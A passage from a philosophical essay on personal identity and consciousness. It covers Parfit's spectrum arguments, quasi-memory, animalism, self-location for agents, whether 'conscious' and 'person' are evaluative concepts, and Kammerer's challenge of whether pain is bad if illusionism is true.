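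Parfit uses three ranges of imaginary operations to argue that "Will I be alive tomorrow?" might be an empty question, though few of us can believe this. In the first, adapted from Bernard Williams, a surgeon flips switches that replace a patient's memories and character, a few at a time, with Napoleon's. If she knows that agony will follow, she will probably dread it however many switches the surgeon flips, which suggests that she would survive without any psychological continuity. In the second, the surgeon replaces more and more of her cells with exact duplicates. Someone always wakes up with all her memories, so we may want to say that she would survive even without her original brain. A philosopher could accept both conclusions by holding that either psychological or physical continuity is enough for survival.

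Parfit rules out that answer with a third range, the combined spectrum, in which the surgeon changes body and mind together.

1. In the first case the surgeon does nothing, and the patient wakes up as usual.
2. In the second, the surgeon replaces a few of her cells with cells like those that Greta Garbo had at the age of thirty. The woman who wakes up has lost a few memories, seems to remember a little of Garbo's life, and has acquired a taste for acting.
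3. In each later case the surgeon replaces slightly more cells, and the woman who wakes up is slightly less like the patient and slightly more like Garbo.
4. In the last case the surgeon destroys the patient's brain and body and builds a copy of Garbo out of new matter.

The patient clearly doesn't survive in the last case, because nothing connects her with the woman who wakes up. So either there is a sharp line between the cases where she survives and those where she doesn't, or the question has no answer in some of the middle cases. If there is a line, a handful of cells and one small change of character make the difference between life and death, and no evidence could show where the line is. Asking the woman who wakes up wouldn't help, because she may be wrong about who she is. Parfit finds such a line even harder to believe in than the alternative, that in the middle cases "Is it still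 her?" is as empty as the question about the club. For someone who has read the surgeon's notes on which cells came from where and which memories remain, "she survived" and "she died, and someone rather like her woke up" describe the same outcome.

Suikkanen's *Parfit on Personal Identity and Ethical Theories* notes that Roy Sorensen objected to the argument on the basis of epistemicism, the view that vague words have sharp boundaries which we cannot know, and that Torin Alter and Stuart Rachels defended the argument. An epistemicist believes that removing a single grain of sand can turn a heap into something that isn't a heap, so she can also accept a hidden line in the spectrum. This weakens the claim that only people who believe in something like a soul can think that questions of identity always have definite answers. It gives less support to the view that a descriptive model needs the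 line. Physicists don't need to know exactly where heaps begin, and it is hard to see why a neurologist would need to know about a similar line between two nearly identical patients.

The argument also assumes that a person's memories and character depend on the state of her brain, an empirical claim that might have been false. Parfit imagines a Japanese woman who claims to remember life as a Celtic warrior in the Bronze Age, and who tells archaeologists where she buried a bracelet shaped like two fighting dragons. They find it there, in earth undisturbed for 2,000 years. If most people could do this, and no other explanation worked, we would have reason to believe in something non-physical that carries memories from one body to another. A descriptive model would then need to include lasting souls to predict what archaeologists will find. Parfit thinks that we have no such evidence, and a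 great deal of evidence that the brain carries our memories.

### Remembering someone else's experiences

Joseph Butler, an eighteenth-century bishop, called Locke's theory a "wonderful mistake". He thought that consciousness of personal identity presupposes identity and so cannot constitute it, just as knowledge cannot constitute the truth it presupposes. We can read this as a charge of circularity, because people can remember only their own experiences. If your brother burned his hand, you may know about it and even picture it, but you can't remember the pain. So saying that the patient remembers the operation already implies that she is the one who had it, and we can't then use her memory to explain what makes her the same person.

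Parfit replies by defining a wider concept, quasi-memory. A person has an accurate quasi-memory of an experience if she seems to remember having it, someone did have it, and her apparent memory depends causally on it in the right way. Ordinary memories are quasi-memories of one's own experiences. To show that a person could also have quasi-memories of someone else's experiences, Parfit describes Jane, who has let surgeons copy some of Paul's memory traces into her brain. Jane has never been to Italy, but she seems to remember seeing lightning fork across the water in Venice and strike both a bell tower and the funnel of a tugboat. Paul remembers seeing this and has kept the newspaper that reported it, so Jane can reasonably conclude that she knows how the lightning looked to him.

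The definition doesn't require the person who seems to remember an experience to be the person who had it, so a reductionist can use quasi-memory to explain what identity consists in without arguing in a circle. The word "someone" still refers to a person, but when Parfit wants a fully impersonal version, he drops it and says only that the experience occurred. Jane does not become Paul by having a few quasi-memories of his experiences, because strong connectedness requires far more than that.

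Butler may instead have meant that when we remember something, we are directly aware of having lasted from then until now. This resembles the claim that consciousness is a datum. Parfit doubts that we have any such awareness. Suppose the scanner leaves the traveller alive on Earth. The traveller thinks, "Snow is falling", and a few minutes later the copy wakes up on Mars, seems to remember having just had that thought, and goes on to think, "So it must be cold". The copy believes he has had two thoughts in a row, but he has had only one, and he couldn't discover this from his experience. Our own impression of having lasted is exactly like his, so it can't be good evidence for a separate self that lasts. Pain is a better candidate for a datum because a whole pain, unlike a whole life, can be present while you attend to it.

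### Thoughts without thinkers

An impersonal account has to refer to thoughts and experiences without saying whose they are. Several philosophers, including Quassim Cassam and John McDowell, have objected to Parfit's view on this point. Georg Lichtenberg suggested in the eighteenth century that Descartes should have said "it is thinking", as we say "it is lightning", instead of "I think". Williams pointed out that if one report reads "It is thought: the kettle is on" and another reads "It is thought: I must turn it off", we can't tell whether the two thoughts occur in one life or two. We need to know this to predict whether anyone will turn off the kettle. The natural solution is to name a thinker, but Parfit answers that we can mention a body instead, as in "In the particular life that now directly depends on body A, it is thought: the kettle is on". The neurologist can easily write like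 this, since the account describes bodies throughout.

P. F. Strawson's objection is harder to answer. Moritz Schlick had suggested that we believe in owners of experience because experiences happen to depend causally on one particular body. Strawson observed that this isn't true of experiences in general, since different people's experiences depend on different bodies. Schlick should have said that *my* experiences depend on one body, but that assumes the owner he hoped to explain away. Madden's *Personal Identity and the Self* sets out some replies for people who think experiences have no bearer, a view with both Eastern and Western defenders. They can pick out experiences by attending to them, as "these", without calling them "mine". They can also treat a mind as a bundle of experiences with direct causal links to one another, in which some thoughts register other members of the bundle.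 My headache is then the headache in the same bundle as this thought about it.

These replies work less well on some theories of perception. If seeing a tree is a relation between a subject and a tree, then the experience can't exist without a subject, just as a collision can't happen without two things that collide. Madden thinks this theory quite strongly supports the existence of a subject. But the subject of an experience need not persist from one experience to the next. Someone could accept that the pain in autumn and the pleasure in spring each have a subject, and still ask what makes those subjects the same person.

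Strawson also discussed a more ambitious argument, from Kant, that we could know nothing about the world around us unless we believed ourselves to be persons who last through time. Parfit put off answering it. Even if the argument is correct, it concerns what the author of a descriptive model has to believe about herself, and it doesn't follow that she has to include persisting persons in the model.

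### Are we organisms?

Perhaps the neurologist's account does mention the patient, as a human organism. Animalists hold that each of us is a human organism, and Olson (2015) gives a powerful argument for this in *On Parfit's view that we are not human beings*. There is a human animal in the hospital bed, and since it has a working brain, it would be odd if it couldn't think. If the patient is not that animal, then two beings in the bed are thinking "My wrist hurts", and she can't find out which of them she is. The obvious way to avoid this is to say that she is the animal.

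If animalists are right, a model that includes organisms already includes us, and biologists can hardly describe life without referring to organisms. Animalism is compatible with reductionism. Suikkanen classifies the view that our identity depends on the continuation of a single biological life as a physical form of reductionism. But animalists have to deny that psychology determines personal identity. Suppose surgeons move Anna's brain into Bella's head, and the person who wakes up remembers Anna's life and nothing of Bella's. Most people think that this person is Anna. According to animalists, she is Bella with a new organ, as she would be after a liver transplant, and she wrongly believes that she is Anna.

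Suikkanen notes that Parfit briefly became an animalist in the 1990s. By 2012 Parfit had concluded that each of us is the part of a human being that does the thinking, something like the brain. On this view, Anna goes where her brain goes, and the animal thinks only in the sense that part of it does.

Olson replies that this depends on a dubious principle about which parts belong to a thinker. If the patient's feet are not part of her because they aren't directly involved in her thinking, then by the same reasoning one part of the animal does its walking and another does its eating. The neurons she uses to imagine faces also presumably differ from those she uses to remember names, so the animal would contain one being who imagines and another who remembers, and nobody who does both. Moreover, a brain can sit in a jar of formaldehyde with no psychology, so if the patient is her brain, she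 can exist without psychological continuity.

These are serious problems for the view that we are brains, but it is less clear that they matter to a descriptive model. After the transplant, animalists and their opponents agree about which brain is in which skull, what the patient remembers, and what name she will give, but disagree about what Anna was. The concept of an organism does not restore an all-or-nothing identity either. Halfway along the combined spectrum, a biologist would presumably be no better able than anyone else to say whether this is still the same animal.

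### Persons in cognitive science

Psychologists, like biologists, may be able to do without the concept of a person. Many philosophers of mind distinguish a personal level, at which people believe things, act for reasons and deserve blame, from a subpersonal level of mechanisms. They think we know the personal-level facts through introspection, common sense or conceptual analysis, and that cognitive scientists have to explain how the mechanisms make those facts possible. Rupert argues in *The Self in the Age of Cognitive Science* that this misdescribes the science. Cognitive scientists try to model data that others can observe and replicate, and he has found no case in which they rejected an otherwise better model because it fitted badly with armchair claims about the personal level. Their models contain whatever helps to account for the data, such as grids of cells that indicate places,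 or the rate at which items fade from a visual buffer.

Rupert does not deny that people have beliefs and conscious states, but he thinks any such states should appear in the models alongside everything else. For example, models of consciousness include both the "global workspace", which makes information widely available, and the unconscious processing of sensory input.

Experimenters keep track of their participants. A psychologist who teaches twenty people a list of words on Monday and tests them on Friday has to match each Friday score with the right person's Monday score. According to Rupert, this commits her only to linking each piece of data to the organism that produced it. That seems right, but she still needs the concept of something that lasts from Monday to Friday, because if two participants secretly swapped places on Friday, she would draw the wrong conclusions about what they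 had forgotten. An organism whose brain stores words is enough for her purposes, and she doesn't have to decide whether that organism is a person.

In ordinary life, "same person" is a useful summary, much as "conscious" is for the anaesthetist. It works because a person's body, memories and character usually stay together. A bank clerk who learns that the woman at the counter opened an account last year can predict, without knowing anything about her neurons, that she will recognise the address on the form and object if her savings have disappeared.

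### Finding oneself on the map

The patient can't learn from the neurologist's account, however complete it is, which of the people in it she is. Suppose it describes two women with broken wrists, one in room 4 and one in room 9, and both are reading it. They read that a nurse will bring morphine to room 4 at noon and to room 9 at three. To find out when her own morphine will come, each woman has to look at the number on her door, because the account contains the same words for both of them.

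The philosopher John Perry wrote about this kind of knowledge in 1979, and Madden reports wide agreement that knowledge stated from no particular perspective can't replace knowledge stated from one's own. David Lewis made a similar point by imagining two gods who know every fact about their world, though neither knows which of the two he is.

"I" seems to work like "now", so an impersonal description that doesn't say which person is me need not be missing a fact. The account gives the date and hour of every event, but a reader who has just woken up may still have to check a clock to find out whether the nurse is due. Nobody concludes from this that "now" names an extra object which the neurologist forgot to list. Similarly, the patient needs to work out which person in the account she is, but the account already describes that person.

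An agent can't act on a map until it knows which object on the map is itself. A reader called Giles explained why in a comment on Kaj_Sotala's LessWrong post *An attempt to dissolve subjective expectation and personal identity* (2013). He described building an agent from a reinforcement learner, a program that learns from reward, by adding a model of the world so that it can plan ahead. The model has to tag one of its objects as "self", because otherwise the part that learns from reward has trouble specifying what the planning part should optimise. Kaj_Sotala agreed that this was what he had been trying to say.

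Suppose ten identical robots carry parcels in a warehouse, and a program steers robot 6 and receives a point for each parcel that robot 6 delivers. Its model predicts the movements of all ten. Without a tag marking robot 6 as the one it controls, the program could calculate the best route for every robot and still have no basis for choosing which command to send to its own wheels. Another commenter, abramdemski, added that an agent would need the tag even if it only planned and did no reward learning, because it has to match its own motors and sensors with the right ones in the model.

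Such a tag is much less than a lasting self. Engineers could disconnect the program from robot 6 overnight and connect it to robot 7, and the program would only need to move the tag to correct its model. The tag also doesn't stand for anything hidden inside the robot. Madden compares our representations of ourselves to the icon on a dashboard map that shows where the car is. If a driver zooms in far enough, the icon may mark an exact point over the engine, but she would be wrong to infer that a tiny second car is there. He thinks people make a similar mistake when they judge themselves to be at a point behind their eyes, and that they are representing the whole human animal.

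An agent that plans for tomorrow needs to predict which robot will carry out tomorrow's part of the plan. This is a question about cause and effect, since the agent must work out which wheels will turn tomorrow because of what the program computes today. Reductionists can accept causal facts like these. One commenter on Kaj_Sotala's post claimed to exist only for an instant, and to care about the future beings who would inherit their memories. Another commenter compared this view to watching a ball move, deciding that it is really a series of balls appearing and disappearing, and refusing to say simply that the ball is moving.

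The two commenters would predict the same path for the ball and could make the same plans for next week, though it is easier to say that the ball is moving. Talking about one lasting thing would be harder if the path divided. For example, if engineers are going to copy the program onto robots 6 and 7 tonight, its model can predict what each robot will do tomorrow, but it can't give both robots the same tag and still use that tag to identify just one of them.

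## Are the two concepts already evaluative?

The LessWrong post *Confused as to usefulness of 'consciousness' as a concept* reports that only moral claims seemed impossible to write without the word "conscious". Personal identity is similar. A neurologist can describe a theft and an arrest entirely in terms of bodies and brains, but a judge who wants to punish the thief has to decide whether the defendant is the same person who committed the theft.

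Perhaps consciousness and personal identity are so easy to drop from a descriptive model because both concepts were already partly moral. This could mean that people's values influence when they call something conscious, or call someone the same person. Or it could mean that the words describe nothing and only express concern or approval, as "hooray" does. The first can be true without the second. Gardeners use "weed" only for plants they don't want, yet anyone who hears that the path is full of weeds learns that something is growing there.

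### Thick concepts

Philosophers call "good" and "wrong" thin concepts, and "cruel", "courageous" and "tactful" thick ones. Applying a thick concept seems to involve both evaluation and non-evaluative description, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts*. If you hear that a headmaster was cruel, you can infer that somebody suffered, and that he either wanted this or didn't much care. You would learn almost nothing about what he did from hearing only that he acted wrongly.

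Some philosophers think we can separate the descriptive and evaluative parts of a concept like "cruel". They take the word to mean something like "causing suffering on purpose or through indifference, and bad for that reason", so a person could keep the description and drop the judgement. Bernard Williams and John McDowell both denied this. In what the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* lists as the disentangling argument, McDowell imagined an outsider who doesn't share a community's moral outlook. If the descriptive part of "cruel" stood on its own, the outsider could learn it and predict which new acts the community would call cruel. McDowell doubted that she could. People call one joke about a man's baldness cruel and another affectionate, and they call it cruel to leave a letter unanswered but not to saw off a gangrenous leg. If all that the cruel acts have in common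 is that they seem to deserve the same disapproval, someone who has no feeling for the disapproval won't know which other acts belong with them. Williams thought that an outsider such as an anthropologist could learn to use the concept without holding the values, but only by imagining the point of view of people who hold them.

A defender of separation can reply that the insiders also learned the word from a limited number of examples, and that they mostly agree about new ones. They must be responding to something in the acts, and a patient outsider could learn to respond to it too, even if she could never define it briefly. Similarly, I can get quite good at predicting which jokes will make my uncle laugh, even if I don't find them funny myself.

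Both sides think that "cruel" has descriptive content. If "conscious" is thick and McDowell is right about thick concepts, removing it from a descriptive model might lose information, because purely descriptive terms can't capture the pattern it picks out. The concept would be easy to drop if the model could keep its descriptive part without the evaluative part, or if it had no descriptive part.

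### Chickens and "zxcv"

The LessWrong post offers a test, which is to replace the last word of "We shouldn't eat chickens because they're conscious" with a meaningless string, giving "We shouldn't eat chickens because they're zxcv." Anyone who reads the new sentence will want to know what being zxcv has to do with whether we may eat something. The post's author thinks we should ask the same about being conscious.

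He sees two possible answers, neither satisfactory. If "conscious" means "having whatever gives a creature moral worth", the sentence means only that we shouldn't eat chickens because they have what makes it wrong to eat them. If it means "able to process information and understand its surroundings", we still need a reason to think that this ability matters morally. People who find the sentence convincing may be using the second meaning to establish that chickens are conscious and the first to conclude that we shouldn't eat them.

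This is a fair complaint about many arguments, but the substitution doesn't show that "conscious" is a moral term. "Don't lick the brush, because the paint contains zxcv" is just as puzzling, and the missing word is "lead", which is descriptive. Replacing any word with a meaningless one removes its descriptive content along with any other meaning it has. The test shows that a reason needs content and that a speaker should be able to say what it is.

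As the early commenter complained, the post also leaves out experience itself. Many people would say that some of what happens to a chicken feels terrible to it, and nobody who hears this is likely to ask what it has to do with ethics. The claim is descriptive even if, as an illusionist will object, the feeling it describes doesn't exist.

### Critch's interviews

Between 2008 and 2018, Andrew Critch asked dozens of people what they meant by "consciousness", as he recounts in *Consciousness as a conflationary alliance term for intrinsically valued internal experiences* (2023). Most were academics he met in graduate school, in fields such as cognitive science, AI and mathematics, and he usually talked to each for one to three hours. He began by asking, "Are you conscious?", and left out the about three people who said no or that they didn't know. He asked the others how they could tell, then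 asked them to pay attention to whatever they had found in themselves and describe it. When they answered with near-synonyms such as "awareness" or "experience", he pushed back, often several times. He wanted them to describe the structure of the process in enough detail that he could in principle write a program to check whether another mind had it.

Critch took few notes and wrote from memory. He recalled about thirty conversations and seventeen notions of consciousness, none given by more than about three people. Some said that consciousness was introspection, a sense that one's life has a purpose, or the felt goodness and badness of pleasure and pain. Others said it was being awake, knowing where one's limbs are, or feeling that words are connected to the things they stand for. One person said it was the sense of balance that goes wrong when you are dizzy. When Critch told people what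 the others had said, more than 80 per cent seemed surprised.

Nearly all of them thought that what they had described was valuable, though he doesn't remember the person who described a sense of balance saying so. He hypothesizes that people learn to use "consciousness" for whichever inner experiences they value for their own sake. This would explain why they agree that conscious beings matter but disagree about what consciousness is. He calls the result a conflationary alliance, a group that holds together because its members haven't noticed that they mean different things by the same word. If one member means introspection and another means pleasure and pain, they can both sign a petition to protect conscious beings and then disagree about whether it covers pigs.

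Commenters on the post objected that Critch had ruled out the words people agree on. "Experience" and "something it is like" are the usual ways to refer to consciousness without committing to a theory of it. Once he had forbidden them and asked for a mechanism, people had to guess, and naturally they guessed differently. They could still all have been talking about one thing, like people who disagreed about the nature of gold before chemistry. Critch replied that people could have converged on one structure and didn't, and that their descriptions were coherent enough to refer to real and distinct processes in the brain. The processes may be real and distinct, but that doesn't establish that each person used "consciousness" to mean the process they ended up describing.

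The claim about value is even weaker. People asked to look inward and pick out something important will probably pick something they value. They also value many inner experiences that nobody proposes as a definition of consciousness, such as the taste of coffee or the feeling of being in love.

Even if Critch is right, all seventeen notions of consciousness are descriptive. A neurologist can test whether a patient knows where his limbs are, and a psychologist can study introspection. On Critch's account, the word "consciousness" has too many descriptive meanings, and people's values help explain which one each person chooses. People who say they are conscious may still be describing themselves, whichever meaning they choose.

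### Who has a mind, and who matters

Psychologists have gathered more systematic evidence of a link between attributing minds and caring about them. Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007), in *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, analysed 2,399 completed online surveys. In each survey, the respondent compared thirteen characters two at a time on a five-point scale. The characters included a baby, a frog, a dog, a man in a persistent vegetative state, a sociable robot, God and the respondent. Each survey covered either one of eighteen mental capacities, such as feeling hungry or making plans, or one of six personal judgements, such as which of the two characters it would be more painful to harm.

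The researchers then found two dimensions that could account for the ratings of mental capacities. They called one Experience, which covered hunger, fear and pain, and the other Agency, which covered self-control, memory and planning. On a scale where 1 means a capacity matched a dimension perfectly, hunger scored 0.97 on Experience and 0.15 on Agency, while self-control scored 0.18 and 0.97. Consciousness, which the survey explained as "having experiences and being aware of things", scored 0.71 and 0.69. So the everyday concept seems to cover both feeling and doing, although the survey's explanation may have led people to think of more than one thing.

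Theriault and Young (2014), in *Taking an "Intentional Stance" on Moral Psychology*, describe research that links Agency with responsibility and Experience with moral rights. For example, we may credit a chess computer with plans and still have no qualms about taking it apart. But they also report work by Justin Sytsma and Edouard Machery that found that both dimensions matter for moral standing.

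These links don't show that attributing a mind is itself a moral judgement. People may care about babies and dogs simply because they think babies and dogs can feel. The survey also contains some evidence against the more radical view that people are only expressing their values when they say who has a mind. The researchers divided the respondents in nine ways, including by political party, strength of religious belief and dog ownership, and compared how much Experience and Agency each group attributed to each character. Of the 234 comparisons, 23 showed a statistically significant difference, while chance alone would produce about twelve at the usual threshold. More religious respondents, for example, saw less Agency in the chimpanzee and more in God. If the radical view were right, we might have expected groups with such different outlooks to disagree more often.

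Philip Robbins and Anthony Jack propose a closer connection between feeling and moral concern. They start from Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, in which we predict what something will do by treating it as having beliefs and goals. In 2006 they argued that people also adopt a phenomenal stance, in which they treat something as a subject of experience and respond to its feelings with instinctive empathy. As evidence that these are separate abilities, they pointed out that psychopaths are often good at working out what other people think but show little fellow feeling, while autistic people seem to have the opposite pattern. Theriault and Young note that the claim about autistic people is controversial.

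Jack and Robbins later ran four studies to test the connection in both directions. In the first two, they varied the description of a creature's mental capacities and measured how much moral concern people had for it. Concern depended mainly on whether the creature could have experiences. In the other two, they varied moral concern and measured how much of a mind people attributed to the creature. More concern led people to attribute more of a mind, and the effect was stronger for experience than for agency.

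This is the best evidence that values influence how people apply the concept. But values also influence how people apply plainly descriptive concepts. A juror who likes the defendant may be readier to believe that he was at home on the night of the burglary, and that doesn't make "at home" a moral term. Motives other than moral concern can have the same effect, and wanting to predict what something will do appears to be one of them. Theriault and Young describe an experiment by Adam Waytz and colleagues, who showed people videos of robots doing things like clearing plates from a table. Some participants only watched, while others could earn a bonus by correctly predicting what the robot would do next. Those who could earn the bonus gave the robots higher ratings for intentions, emotions and consciousness.

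These studies may not concern phenomenal consciousness at all. Wyrwa argues in *The bad and the good about the phenomenal stance* that work in experimental philosophy suggests ordinary people have no concept of it, and that defenders of the phenomenal stance often confuse phenomenal states with emotional ones. If so, the experiments show that people care more about creatures they think are frightened or sad, but leave the question about phenomenal consciousness open.

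### Do moral facts decide whether fish feel pain?

Gough (2024), in *Phenomenal consciousness and moral status*, goes further than the psychologists: he thinks that moral facts partly determine which creatures are conscious. His main evidence is the scientific debate about fish. Both sides agree that an injured fish enters a state that makes it avoid further damage, competes with its other motives, responds to painkillers and changes its later behaviour. They disagree about whether this state is pain. Gough infers that their underlying disagreement is about how closely, and in which respects, a state must resemble human pain to count as pain.

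Some researchers say they choose their criteria for pain to fit its function, which is to avoid damage. Gough replies that they also test whether a fish will give something up to get a painkiller, and giving something up for relief does not prevent damage. This criterion makes sense if they are looking for a state that is bad for the fish. He concludes that the relevant similarities are the morally important ones, and suggests that "conscious" may be a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates.

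He allows for two versions of the view. On the first, a fish's nervous system and behaviour might settle whether it is conscious, while moral facts explain why those features count. He compares this to teapots. Whether an object is a teapot may depend entirely on its shape, size and resistance to heat, but those are the requirements because of how people make tea. On the second version, a creature's moral status is itself one of the facts that make it conscious.

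Someone who thinks that there is a further fact about what fish feel can explain the debate without either version. If an injured fish gives something up to get a painkiller, that is good evidence that the injury feels bad, because a mere reflex wouldn't lead the fish to do it. Researchers look for this evidence because suffering matters, but that doesn't make their findings evaluative, just as tumour biology is still biology even though doctors study it because tumours kill people. Gough's proposal is more attractive to someone like Anthis, who thinks that once we know everything about the fish's capacities, we can only decide what to call them. If that is right, it would be strange to decide without considering what the word is for.

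Most people think that a fish's pain would matter because of how it feels. On the version where moral status makes a creature conscious, the fish's state counts as a feeling partly because the fish matters, so the explanation seems circular. Gough answers that two facts may each help to explain the other, and that the teapot version avoids the problem. On that version, people use their values to choose the criteria, which are then ordinary descriptions that a neurologist could include in a model.

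### "Person" as a forensic term

Locke added a chapter on identity to his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* in 1694, in which he called "person" "a forensic term, appropriating actions and their merit". "Forensic" here means relating to law courts. He thought we need the concept to assign actions to the people who must answer for them, so it applies only to intelligent beings who can follow a law and be happy or miserable. He imagined a prince's soul, with all its memories, entering a cobbler's body. He held that the body would then belong to the same person as the prince, accountable only for what the prince did, though the neighbours would say he was the same man as the cobbler.

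Locke also defines a person without mentioning courts, as a thinking being with reason and reflection that can consider itself as itself at different times and places. And he thinks courts can be mistaken about persons. When a man commits a crime while drunk and truly remembers nothing of it, a human court may justly punish him, because it can prove what he did and he can't prove that he has no consciousness of it. Locke expects God to know better on the day of judgement. The court is trying to find out something about the man's mind and may get it wrong, which would make no sense if "the same person" simply meant "whoever the court should hold responsible".

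So Locke's claim fits Gough's account of the teapot rather well. Memory is the relevant link because the purpose is to hold people responsible, and the facts about memory then settle who did what. Someone with a different purpose could choose a different link. For example, an insurer who wants to know how long a policyholder's liver will last has good reason to follow the body instead of memory.

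The moral uses of "person" are also more varied than Locke's definition suggests. Theriault and Young quote Dennett's remark that when we declare a man insane, we stop holding him accountable and deny him most of his rights, but we still treat him as a person in most ways and would not excuse ourselves for hurting him. "Person" can therefore mean someone who must answer for his actions or someone we owe decent treatment, and a man can be a person in only the second sense.

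Even if "person" is evaluative, "the same person" may not be. "Villain" is an evaluative word, but a reader who wants to know whether the villain in chapter nine is the one from chapter two only has to follow the plot. Locke would answer that what counts as the same depends on the kind of thing we are tracking. In his example, a prince's consciousness enters a cobbler's body, and the result is the same person as the prince but the same man as the cobbler. Even if Locke is right, we could still describe the memories and the body without mentioning anyone's guilt.

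### Moral character and identity

In *The Essential Moral Self* (2014), Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols asked people which changes to someone's mind would most affect who that person is. Across five experiments, people ranked moral traits above every other mental faculty. Memories came next, especially emotional and autobiographical ones, and perception mattered little. In 2015 they published a survey of people whose relatives had Alzheimer's disease, frontotemporal dementia or ALS, a disease that mainly attacks the nerves controlling movement. Relatives of people with frontotemporal dementia, which often damages moral behaviour, reported the greatest disruption of identity. Locke, who based personal identity on memory, would have expected more disruption from Alzheimer's, which is better known for destroying memory.

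Judgments about a person's true self provide similar evidence. AAU, an association of American universities, reports a survey of 248 people about characters who had suffered adversity in childhood. People tended to attribute a character's bad behavior to his upbringing and blame him less for it, but they tended to see his good behavior as showing who he was deep down and praise him more for it.

Neither result is necessarily about numerical identity. A woman who says that her husband is no longer the man she married still visits him, still calls him her husband, and assumes that his bank account is still his. She probably means that he has changed in the ways that mattered most to her. People who give a high rating to "he is a different person now" may mean only this, and the word "he" suggests that they do.

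If they do mean more, their judgement still has descriptive content. Parfit counts character traits such as kindness and honesty as psychological connections. A man's family can observe whether he has become less kind, and his doctors can try to predict it. The experiments suggest that people give some connections more weight than others because they care about them more. A descriptive model can record that the husband has kept his memories but lost his sympathy for other people. It can also record that his wife minds the loss of sympathy more than she would have minded a loss of memory, but whether she is right to mind it more is a separate question.

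## If nothing is phenomenally conscious, is pain still bad?

Most people who want the woman in hospital to have morphine would say that her wrist hurts and that hurting feels awful. Strong illusionists think that none of her mental states has ever felt like anything. They agree that she cries out, that she badly wants something to stop, and that introspection represents it to her as awful. They still have to say whether it is bad and, if so, why.

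Kammerer, an illusionist, calls this the normative challenge. He thinks every answer to it has drawbacks and that illusionists should say which ones they accept, but he doesn't claim that the challenge refutes illusionism. He assumes that judgements about value can be true or false, and that we can conceive of beings with phenomenal states even if we are all zombies.

### Two theses about feeling and value

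A situation has intrinsic value if it is good or bad in itself, whatever it leads to. A property grounds that value if the situation is good or bad because of it. Kammerer's weaker thesis, Phenomenal Value, is that some standard phenomenal properties ground intrinsic value, or would ground it if anything had them. "Standard" restricts the thesis to properties that believers in phenomenal consciousness consider common, such as the feeling of pain. Illusionists can accept the thesis because it includes "or would ground it". They can agree that a phenomenal pain would be bad without believing that anyone has had one, just as I can agree that a dragon would be frightening without believing in dragons.

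The stronger thesis, Exclusive Phenomenal Value, adds that no non-phenomenal property in the actual world grounds intrinsic value. Very roughly, this means that nothing matters without consciousness. Other things may still contribute to the value of a conscious life. Suppose a machine gives one woman all the experiences of an explorer while another woman really explores. Defenders of the thesis can say the real explorer's life is better, as long as they don't think exploring has value by itself. Hedonists who take pleasure and pain to be feelings accept the stronger thesis, and so do many philosophers who aren't hedonists. Kammerer finds it hard to name a view that explicitly denies the weaker one.

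Phenomenal Value also helps to justify two ordinary beliefs. The first, which Kammerer calls Consciousness Contrast, is that conscious pain matters far more than unconscious pain. Surgeons give painkillers to prevent pain that the patient would notice, and nobody worries much about subliminal pain that may occur in the patient's brain under anaesthetic. The second, Sentience Contrast, is that creatures capable of pain and pleasure matter far more than everything else. This is why we care at least a little about cows and birds for their own sake, but not about bacteria or rocks. It is also why people who change their minds about whether lobsters feel pain often change their minds about boiling them. Both beliefs make sense if some feelings are bad in themselves and only some states and creatures have feelings.

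### Piotr and his zombie twin

To support Phenomenal Value, Kammerer describes a case he calls Pure Suffering. Piotr has a rare disease. Every night he wakes up and, for an hour, feels the most excruciating pain imaginable, so intense that he can't move or speak. Then he goes back to sleep. By morning he has forgotten the episode, and it leaves no trace in his unconscious memory or psychological dispositions.

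Ordinary pain has effects that might be what makes it bad. It makes people scream, spoils their work, and leaves them dreading the next attack. Kammerer removes these effects from Piotr's case, but Piotr's hour still seems terrible, and it seems terrible because of how he feels. If that is right, at least one standard phenomenal property would ground intrinsic value.

Kammerer uses Zombie World to test the stronger thesis. It is physically identical to our world, so people there shout when they are hurt, but nobody feels anything. He chooses it because it is the hardest case for anyone who thinks that only feelings matter. A universe of drifting gas might seem worthless just because nobody in it wants anything. Zombie World has libraries, weddings and funerals, so if it too seems worthless, the missing feelings must be the reason. Kammerer's own intuitions about it are unclear. He expects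 some readers to think it has no value, and others to find some in its beauty, its complexity or its inhabitants' desires.

Kammerer then considers one inhabitant, Zombie Piotr, who wakes every night in a state physically and functionally identical to Piotr's. If we define judgements and desires by what they do, Zombie Piotr judges that everything is awful and has an ardent desire for it to stop. Kammerer calls this Pure Zombie Suffering. If it is even slightly bad, then something other than phenomenal feeling has negative value, and Exclusive Phenomenal Value is false. Kammerer thinks it is somewhat bad, but much less bad than Piotr's Pure Suffering.

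### The nihilist option

An illusionist who accepts Exclusive Phenomenal Value has to conclude that nothing is good or bad. On this view, the hospital patient is no better off after the morphine than before it.

Kammerer doesn't assume that nihilism is false. J. L. Mackie defended it for reasons that had nothing to do with consciousness. But it is hard to live with and may be hard to believe, because if nothing has value, it is false that we should believe that nothing does. If nihilism is true, a doctor had no good reason to become one, but she still has no reason to change what she does. Suppose she thinks it 90 per cent likely that nothing matters and 10 per cent likely that pain is bad. She should still give morphine to a patient in pain, because her choice matters only if pain is bad.

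### The moderate option

A moderate illusionist rejects Exclusive Phenomenal Value but accepts Phenomenal Value. Some non-illusionists also reject Exclusive Phenomenal Value. *Consciousness Ain't All That* (Levy 2024) argues that we should take very seriously the view that functional properties are what make a creature matter morally, and that phenomenal consciousness may add relatively little.

The moderate can therefore say that real pain is bad. But Kammerer argues that the moderate will almost certainly have to say it is less bad than people think.

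1. People think that pain has a phenomenal feel and that it is very bad.
2. If it had this feel, the feel would be enough to make it that bad.
3. It doesn't have the feel.
4. So if real pain is exactly as bad as people think, some non-phenomenal property must be enough to make it exactly that bad.
5. The same must be true of every other experience whose feel would have had value.
6. In that case, if believers in phenomenal consciousness were right, each of these experiences would have two separate properties, either of which was enough to ground the whole of its value.

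Kammerer calls this an "amazing coincidence". If a town discovered that the company insuring all its houses had never existed, a resident who claimed that everyone was still fully covered would have to believe that some other company happened to insure each house for exactly the same sum. That could be true of one or two houses, but it would be strange for the whole town.

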